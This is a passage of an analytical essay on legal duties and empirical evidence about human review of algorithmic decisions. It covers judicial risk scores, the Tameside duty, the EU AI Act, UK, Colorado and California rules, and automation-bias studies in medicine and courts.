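An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2017 argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical. The warnings mention critics' doubts but not how serious those doubts are. A judge who reads that a score of 8 out of 10 may be too high for a Black defendant does not learn whether to treat it as a 7 or a 3. Few judges could work this out for themselves, and courts are under pressure to use the tools.

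People also tend to stay close to a number they have seen, even when they know it means nothing. In an experiment published in 2006, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll dice to determine the sentence a prosecutor would demand for a shoplifter. The dice were loaded to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled nine gave average sentences of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled three. The experiment did not involve software, and the effect of a risk score could be smaller or larger. But judges who receive a written warning about a risk score have to discount a number that at least seems informative, which is probably harder than discounting dice. Field studies of judges who receive risk scores give more direct, though mixed, evidence of how much the scores matter.

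The warnings may still help the defence, because a lawyer can quote them to the judge and ask what evidence, apart from the score, supports a finding of high risk. This would be more useful if judges also had to explain how much weight they gave the score.

### Suing the judge

A defendant who thinks a judge simply adopted a machine's answer can appeal, but can almost never get damages. In August 2026 a court ruled that judicial immunity covered a judge accused of handing a decision to AI. In the United States this immunity protects judges from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they had no jurisdiction at all. It is much stronger than the qualified immunity that Ryan Kilmer, the Kentucky detective, failed to obtain at the start of his case, because even an obvious error does not defeat it.

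A judge who hands over a decision should still be immune from suit. Judicial immunity exists to stop disappointed litigants from pursuing judges personally, and an appeal can correct the decision whether a person or a machine drafted it. If handing over a decision meant that the judge had not performed a judicial act, losing parties could sue any judge whose clerk had written most of the opinion.

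Appeals work best when the machine's errors are visible. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders and later explained that staff had drafted them with AI and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. If a judge approved a well-written order without reading it, that would be much harder to detect.

### The English duty to find out

*Loomis* allows a judge to consider a score without knowing how well it works. In English public law, by contrast, courts ask whether an official knew enough to make the decision. The House of Lords decided the leading case, *Tameside*, in 1976. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that *Tameside* applies to AI.

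A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted it could do so in time, especially since teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock examined whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary lost because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

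Fox's procedure would probably have failed on both counts. The question under the American statute was whether a recipient had failed to fulfil the purposes of a grant, but Fox asked whether the project related to DEI. He also did nothing to find out what the term meant in ChatGPT's answers.

Under the *Tameside* duty, the authority mainly decides for itself how far to investigate. The High Court explained in 2014, in a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, that judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. They do not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

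Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more officials rely on the system, the more they should find out about it. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar, doubts that the usual standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central to a rational decision as reliance on the system grows.

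The test may already be getting stricter where someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the home secretary has a stricter duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

English judges have required one public body to investigate its software, although under a statute rather than *Tameside*. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty by using live facial recognition without trying to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The court understood why the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers the equality duty alongside *Tameside* as a possible way to challenge decisions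 made without adequate data. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were.

Trade secrecy need not be a great obstacle to this kind of inquiry, because an authority can learn how reliable a system is without learning how it works. A council could run several hundred old cases through the software and compare the results with what happened. In *Loomis*, a study of how often Wisconsin offenders with each score reoffended would have been more useful to the judge than the formula.

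Individual caseworkers cannot be expected to run such a study, but the authority could run it once and tell them which kinds of case the system tends to get wrong. If it never did, a claimant could argue under *Tameside* that the decision was unlawful, even if the caseworker had spent a long time on the file.

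## Laws that define real human review: the EU, the UK, Colorado and California

The *Tameside* duty mostly leaves public bodies to decide how much checking is enough. Several newer laws are more specific about what counts as a human decision, and they also apply to private companies. They place almost all their duties on the organisation rather than the reviewer.

Suppose software has scored and ranked 200 applicants for a job at a large company. A recruiter approves all 200 rankings in one hour, inviting the top 20 applicants to interview and rejecting the other 180. She spends two minutes on each of the top 20, reading their answers and CVs. That leaves less than seven seconds for each person she rejects, so she looks only at their score before approving the ranking. She could change any ranking but changes none. The company hires this way in Munich, Leeds, Denver and Los Angeles.

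### The EU: duties for those who build and use the system

In Munich, the main rule is still Article 22 of the GDPR, read with the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines against token human involvement. The recruiter has the authority to change a ranking, but for 180 applicants she considers only a score, and the guidelines expect her to consider all the relevant data. A regulator could reasonably call those rejections solely automated, and the company would then need one of the article's exceptions. To argue that they weren't solely automated, the company would need better evidence of her work than Uber gave the Amsterdam court.

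The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
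- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all, and
- interrupt it safely.

This list describes a good reviewer fairly well, but it does not bind the reviewer. Article 14 sets requirements for the system, and the Act makes the provider responsible for meeting them. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employee who ignores her training and approves everything does not herself breach either article. A self-employed recruiter who used the software under her own authority would also be a deployer, with duties under Article 26.

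Only Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, and its wording is mild, since a reviewer can be fully aware that people tend to defer to software and still defer to it. Neither article specifies how long a review should take. The best argument that the recruiter's seven seconds were too short is probably that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job, but no court has decided this.

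The Act is much more specific about face recognition. If a system identifies someone remotely by comparing their face with a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate. Article 26 also prohibits police from relying solely on a match from recorded footage to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. A police force in the EU would break that rule if its detective did what Ryan Kilmer allegedly did in Kentucky.

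The company in Munich has until 2 December 2027 to prepare, because an amendment in summer 2026 postponed the duties for recruitment software from 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, the provider will have to document that its system meets Article 14, and the deployer will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the logs record each click, a regulator could use them to see how quickly the recruiter worked.

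The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that appointing a reviewer achieves much by itself. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that the EDPS considers too optimistic. One is that a decision can't be automated if a human makes the final choice. In Durham, England, police officers made the final decision on whether to send suspects to a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed a computer rating of each suspect's risk of reoffending. Another is that people who can override a system feel free to do so. They may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

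Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS therefore wants a "presumption of automation by default". The organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly. The company in Munich would have to assume that applicants were being rejected on the score alone, and ask how a bad score would be caught. The paper offers this as advice and expressly gives no legal interpretation.

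The EDPS also calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Article 14 uses the word "effectively" without defining it. If regulators read it as the EDPS does, a provider could not comply just by supplying an override button and a warning about automation bias. The provider would also need some evidence that people using the system catch errors.

### The UK: a separate answer for each applicant

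Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision is based on profiling, which includes the recruiter's scores.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what makes human involvement meaningful in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

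Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their software only supported human decisions. They told hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

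The recruiter in Leeds does much the same. All 200 applicants went through the same procedure, but only her decisions to interview 20 of them involved meaningful human review, so the company can't use her care with the shortlist to defend the 180 rejections. It also can't defend them by saying that its staff chose how the software weights each quality. The ICO points out that staff choose these weights long before any decision about a particular person, so their involvement at that stage can't change the decision.

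The rejections may still be lawful, because the UK has dropped its general prohibition on solely automated decisions and now restricts them mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health data. In other cases, Article 22C requires the company to tell applicants about the decision and give them much the same safeguards as the EU's Article 22, including human intervention on request.

A UK company that openly automates its rejections and offers these safeguards is therefore in a better legal position than one that has a recruiter click through the rejections and offers no safeguards. This reduces the incentive to fake a review. Many employers may prefer to automate openly anyway. In a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, cited by the ICO, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

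For the rejections to count as human decisions, the recruiter needs to weigh up every applicant. In the ICO's example of good practice, the recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, and has other material such as CVs. The example doesn't give a minimum time. The employer is largely responsible for showing all this, because the UK GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The ICO criticised employers for not consistently showing how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications.

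### Colorado: if the employer saw the score, it counted

Colorado enacted SB 26-189 in May 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier one that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, 2026). It applies to software that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. To meet that standard, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

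An applicant could hardly prove that from outside the company, so the state attorney general's rules help them. The version adopted on 19 November, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, presumes that software's score or ranking of a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. German law now makes a similar presumption about SCHUFA's scores.

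The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Evidence that the employer's decision departed from the software's output also helps. Article 14, Article 22A and Colorado's August draft don't mention time.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's score. The presumption still applies, but this manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who just hires the top name on the list cannot.

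The August draft contained a stricter alternative, which the department did not adopt. It listed as useful evidence a judgment that the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the output. Recording such a judgment is still a sensible precaution for a company that expects to have to prove independent review.

In Denver the recruiter saw all 200 scores, so the presumption covers every applicant. She might rebut it for the 20 she invited to interview, but the important duties concern the 180 who were turned down, and she has no evidence of independent review for any of them. The company must therefore send each of them a disclosure within 30 days explaining what part the software played. They can then request a human review. The company must acknowledge the request within 10 days and finish the review, without AI assistance, within 45.

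For this later review, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) calls for a reviewer who, where feasible, did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer needs training and enough knowledge of the subject to understand the evidence, and the company must protect them from pressure and retaliation by management. The company must also keep a record of who the reviewer was, what evidence they had, when they worked on the case and why they decided as they did.

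If one in ten of the rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the company would spend nine hours on reviews. That is almost as long as the ten hours the recruiter would have needed to spend three minutes on every application in the first place. The law requires a later review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins asks whether that could mean reconsidering hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants. Under the August draft, the company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

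One of the draft's examples suggests that some of these reviews could be minimal. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. If the company in Denver set a minimum score for interviews, it could argue that its reviewers only had to check that the software had applied that minimum correctly. This seems hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome.

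The company could also try to avoid Colorado's law by changing the software, because the law excludes tools that summarise or present information for human review without producing a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference. If the company turned off the scores and kept the summaries, the recruiter would at least have to read something about each person. But a summary can still steer her by leaving out an applicant's best qualification, and she would have no way of knowing it was missing.

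The presumption determines whether the law covers the decision, not whether the company discriminated. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. As of early December 2026, the adopted rules were not yet final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

### California: involvement in hiring, corroboration in firing

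California has two relevant sets of rules. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that several commenters complained that the proposed definition could cover nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

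Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement must meet three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The recruiter in Los Angeles probably meets the first and third conditions, but she analysed only the score for the 180 people she rejected. If she had read their applications properly, the rules on automated decisions would not apply to her decisions. California has no presumption like Colorado's, so the privacy agency would presumably have to show that her review fell short.

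Rejected applicants in California may gain less than those in Colorado. The company must tell people about the software before using it and explain afterwards, on request, how the software produced its output and how the company used that output. Businesses must generally also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, except when hiring software only assesses whether someone can do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California's regulations also exempt smaller businesses, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size.

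The second law, SB 947, applies to discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a similar bill the year before. In August, Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) described the bill as also covering hiring. But according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the duties in the signed law arise when an employer disciplines or fires someone, so it would not help the applicants in Los Angeles.

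The law prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a notice afterwards.

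If the recruiter had spent her hour approving 200 dismissals instead, she could not have complied, because nobody can find and read a personnel record in 18 seconds. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, so the company would owe at most $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Employees cannot sue under the law themselves.

Of these laws, only SB 947 bars an employer from using the output if the reviewer finds no supporting evidence. Its weakness is that a reviewer who looks for support will often find some, especially if they open only the flagged employee's file. The supporting evidence may also derive from the software, for instance if a manager wrote a poor evaluation after seeing a low productivity score. Detroit's rules on photo lineups handle this better because they require evidence independent of the facial recognition match.

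### The objection that this only produces paperwork

Businesses and workers' advocates have both argued that rules like these will change what organisations write down more than what reviewers do. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, made the business case to Colorado's regulator on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The October draft presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the reviewer saw it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this test "penalizes accuracy" because it would also catch a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently.

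A reviewer can often agree with the software without relying on it. Suppose that the software and an independent reviewer each make the right yes-or-no decision on 90 per cent of applicants, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree about 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the reviewer never looks at the score. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, no longer makes agreement a condition of the presumption. This widens the presumption to every score the employer looks at, including those the reviewer rejects, and disagreement is now one way to rebut it.

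The wider rule seems easier to defend, because it stops treating careful and careless reviewers alike once the employer produces its records. But even a careful reviewer has to keep those records. Crenshaw complains that the state published no estimate of compliance costs, and he wanted companies to have at least a year to prepare.

From the other side, Khan notes that researchers have called keeping a human in the process "procedural theater". Some American bills would exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI if a human did even a cursory review. Another worry is that the reviewer will get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the recruiter signs 200 forms saying that she considered each applicant, the forms protect the company and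 make her the obvious person to accuse.

Colorado's regulator told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust, though Crenshaw notes that this is not binding. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft also tried to rule out boilerplate by requiring reviewers to give reasons that concerned the evidence in the case and did not recite the software's general logic. The ICO recognises that employers buy these tools to save labour, and lets them either involve a human in every decision or provide the safeguards for automated ones. It does not accept that careful review of the best candidates makes up for ignoring the rest.

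The ICO's answer is more convincing, because a company that doesn't want to pay for ten hours of reading can say so and skip the forms about human review. Colorado's records would expose a careless reviewer who works quickly, because seven seconds between clicks is hard to explain. They would be less useful against one who leaves each application open for three minutes while doing something else. A company that kept no records would have 60 days to fix the problem after the attorney general raised it.

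## How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Colorado, California and the EU want reviewers to have the authority and knowledge to override a system, and assume that such reviewers will often notice when it is wrong. In experiments, doctors frequently fail to notice a system's mistakes. American judges often depart from risk scores, but in the first randomised trial in a working court, seeing the score did not make their decisions more accurate.

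### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The simplest way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

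| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, rather than with no suggestion, so part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The researchers also used a simulated system that was wrong far more often than a hospital would be likely to accept.

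Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o, a model now well behind the best. Half the doctors received the model's answers unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six answers.

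The doctors who received unaltered answers averaged 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent. These averages understate the effect of an error, because the others received sound advice in half of their cases. If they did as well as the first group on those cases, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 62 per cent of the cases with a planted error (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

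About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may have avoided its errors by never seeing them. The comparison group had good advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The same article reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

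People who have deferred to a machine may not know it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a review of automation complacency in healthcare, describe a 2023 trial in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy. However, nearly half of the errors the clinicians made while using it were associated with its misleading advice, and every clinician the researchers interviewed denied having been misled. A doctor or loan officer who testifies that they used their own judgment may therefore be sincere but wrong.

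### Recruiters and bankers who receive biased advice

Unlike a planted misdiagnosis, discrimination usually isn't visible in a single case. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct it anyway. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one programmed to be fair.

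Participants were equally likely to follow the fair system or the biased one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was biased. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

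The experiment suggests that an employer can reduce discrimination more by choosing and testing its software than by telling recruiters to watch out for bias. It doesn't show that the participants were careless. They had little chance to learn from colleagues or from later results, which a company could give its reviewers by checking its decisions in bulk.

### Judges who ignore the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In a trial that began in 2017, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula recommends one of the two options. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael,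 Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent of cases where the judge did not, so showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A claimant or regulator would usually have only the first figure, and could greatly overestimate how much the tool influenced the judge.

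The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge demanded cash from someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, or released on a signature bond someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe what a person who had to post cash would have done on a signature bond. But because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups without knowing either rate. They found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

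The judge was probably right to reject many of the recommendations, even though seeing them didn't help. Of the 232 decisions that went against a recommendation the judge had seen, 162 were more lenient than the tool recommended, and following the tool every time would have meant demanding cash unnecessarily more often.

The trial took place in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a single judge deciding cases both with and without the tool, so other judges might react differently. The average effect could also be small because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found some signs that the tool led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*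 (2025) uses simulations based on the trial to examine how judges' biases can change the estimated effect. For instance, a judge who sees the tool's advice in half of all cases might start to anticipate it in the rest, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders in 2002, which recommended an alternative to jail or prison for those with the lowest scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise very similar. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, so the score influenced some sentences. But judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative, and their use of the scores appeared to decline over time, the opposite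 of what one would expect if familiarity made people complacent. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Many of these overrides were probably deliberate, because the score treated youth as a major risk factor, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. In an appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compared offenders with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Judges used their discretion to give young offenders sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older ones, but they also gave Black offenders sentences about 12 per cent longer than others.

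Judges who stopped looking at the score lost little useful information. According to the same appendix, if one picks at random an offender who went on to commit another felony and one who didn't, the first had the higher score only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". The study attributes this less to distrust of machines than to local customs about pre-sentence reports and to changes the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of opposition.

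Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude from evidence like this, in *Man and Machine*, that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. This counts against the assumption that people simply obey computers. A rule to stop Virginia's judges from rubber-stamping the scores would have addressed something they weren't doing.

But the conclusion may not apply to doctors or recruiters. Most courtroom tools are simple checklists that add up points for facts the judge already knows. Judges also have aims other than predicting crime, such as punishing people in proportion to what they did, so they often have reasons to depart from even an accurate score. Scan-reading software, by contrast, is built to answer the same question the radiologist is asking. The court studies also included no planted errors, so they are better measures of how often judges disagree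 with a tool than of how often they catch its mistakes.

### Trusting a machine too much and too little

A reviewer can accept too many wrong recommendations and also reject too many right ones. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 cases out of 100, and a reviewer overrides 25 of the 100 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, she corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers and reverses 20 of the 80 right ones. Someone would diagnose automation bias if they looked only at the mistakes she missed, but would think her very independent if they looked only at her override rate.

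Good reviewing therefore depends on which cases people override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. Both groups seem to have considered details beyond the algorithm's recommendation, but only the better judges chose useful ones.

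Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with a chatbot and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the chatbot and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. The chatbot working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Doctors who had the chatbot may have rejected its correct answers or asked it the wrong questions, and a warning not to trust it would hardly have helped with either problem.

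### What helps reviewers catch errors

One promising remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. This makes a radiologist look better to mock jurors, and some evidence suggests that it also improves decisions. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think harder, including asking for a decision first. Participants who used these designs relied less on wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be a problem for employers who want staff to use them all day.

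Deciding before seeing the machine's answer doesn't fully protect reviewers from its mistakes. In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed blood diseases and then answered again after seeing a model's response. When the response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and a doctor whose answer stayed the same may have ignored bad advice. The doctors were also more likely to rate the misleading responses poorly, so they apparently noticed problems in some of them.

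*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. This raises doubts about the FDA's policy of exempting some software from regulation partly because doctors can review the basis for its advice. An explanation probably helps most when it mentions a fact the doctor can check, such as the patient's age, and least when it is just a fluent argument for the answer.

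Seeded errors are mistakes that an organisation plants to keep reviewers alert. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen it fail occasionally during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. The radiologists in the mammogram study had instead trained on ten correct suggestions in a row.

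Planting errors in live work is harder, because someone has to remove each one before it affects a real person. But unlike the other remedies, it measures performance. A company that adds 50 fictitious applicants with obviously wrong scores to a year's applications would learn how many its recruiters catch. That catch rate would be much better evidence of real review than a signature, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the system makes.

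A 1993 flight-simulation study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suggests that workload matters. Participants often missed failures of an automated system when they had other tasks, but noticed them far more reliably when monitoring was their only job. The study varied the number of tasks rather than the minutes per case, so it doesn't show whether a recruiter needs one minute or ten. Janhonen and colleagues recommend better working conditions and less mental strain, but warn that verification tasks can add to fatigue when staff experience them as pointless rubber-stamping. A law that requires a form for every decision could easily have that effect.

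Another approach is to change what the AI shows reviewers. Janhonen and colleagues report that the researchers who ran the 2023 trial proposed withholding the AI's output in some circumstances, and found that this reduced clinicians' errors. Researchers who studied electrocardiograms suggested displaying several possible diagnoses instead of one, so that the reader still has to choose.

### Does liability make people check?

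Psychologists have found mixed results from making people answer for their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students using a simulated flight system made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance. But telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference in a 1998 study. Pilots who already felt responsible for their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though perhaps only because they were more conscientious to begin with.

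None of these experiments tested legal liability, which is a different kind of pressure from having to explain a decision to a researcher the same afternoon. A reviewer who could be liable faces a small chance of a lawsuit, perhaps three years later, in which an employer or insurer will probably pay. Liability could plausibly make reviewers more careful, but so far that claim rests on general theories of deterrence rather than on evidence about people who review machines.

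Liability could make automation bias worse. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, a much larger effect than in Dane County. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judges. Since judges are generally immune from damages, those consequences must be mostly public criticism. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score could support a lenient decision as a second opinion.

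If agreeing with the machine protects people from blame, harsher penalties for mistakes give them more reason to agree. Mock jurors who punish a radiologist for overriding a correct alert create the same incentive. A court could weaken that incentive by asking what the reviewer examined rather than whether they agreed with the system. The benefits of protection from blame were also unequal in Albright's study, where judges varied in how closely they followed the lenient recommendations. This widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

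### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues, drawing on earlier research, that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. It also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a dubious algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

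Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions in each emergency and blocked the rest as unsafe. Participants with one option made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible after a crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, and their decisions were no better. The participants were not experts, and nobody could get hurt. Still, a company that lets its reviewers do nothing except approve may get good results from the system while still having a person to blame.

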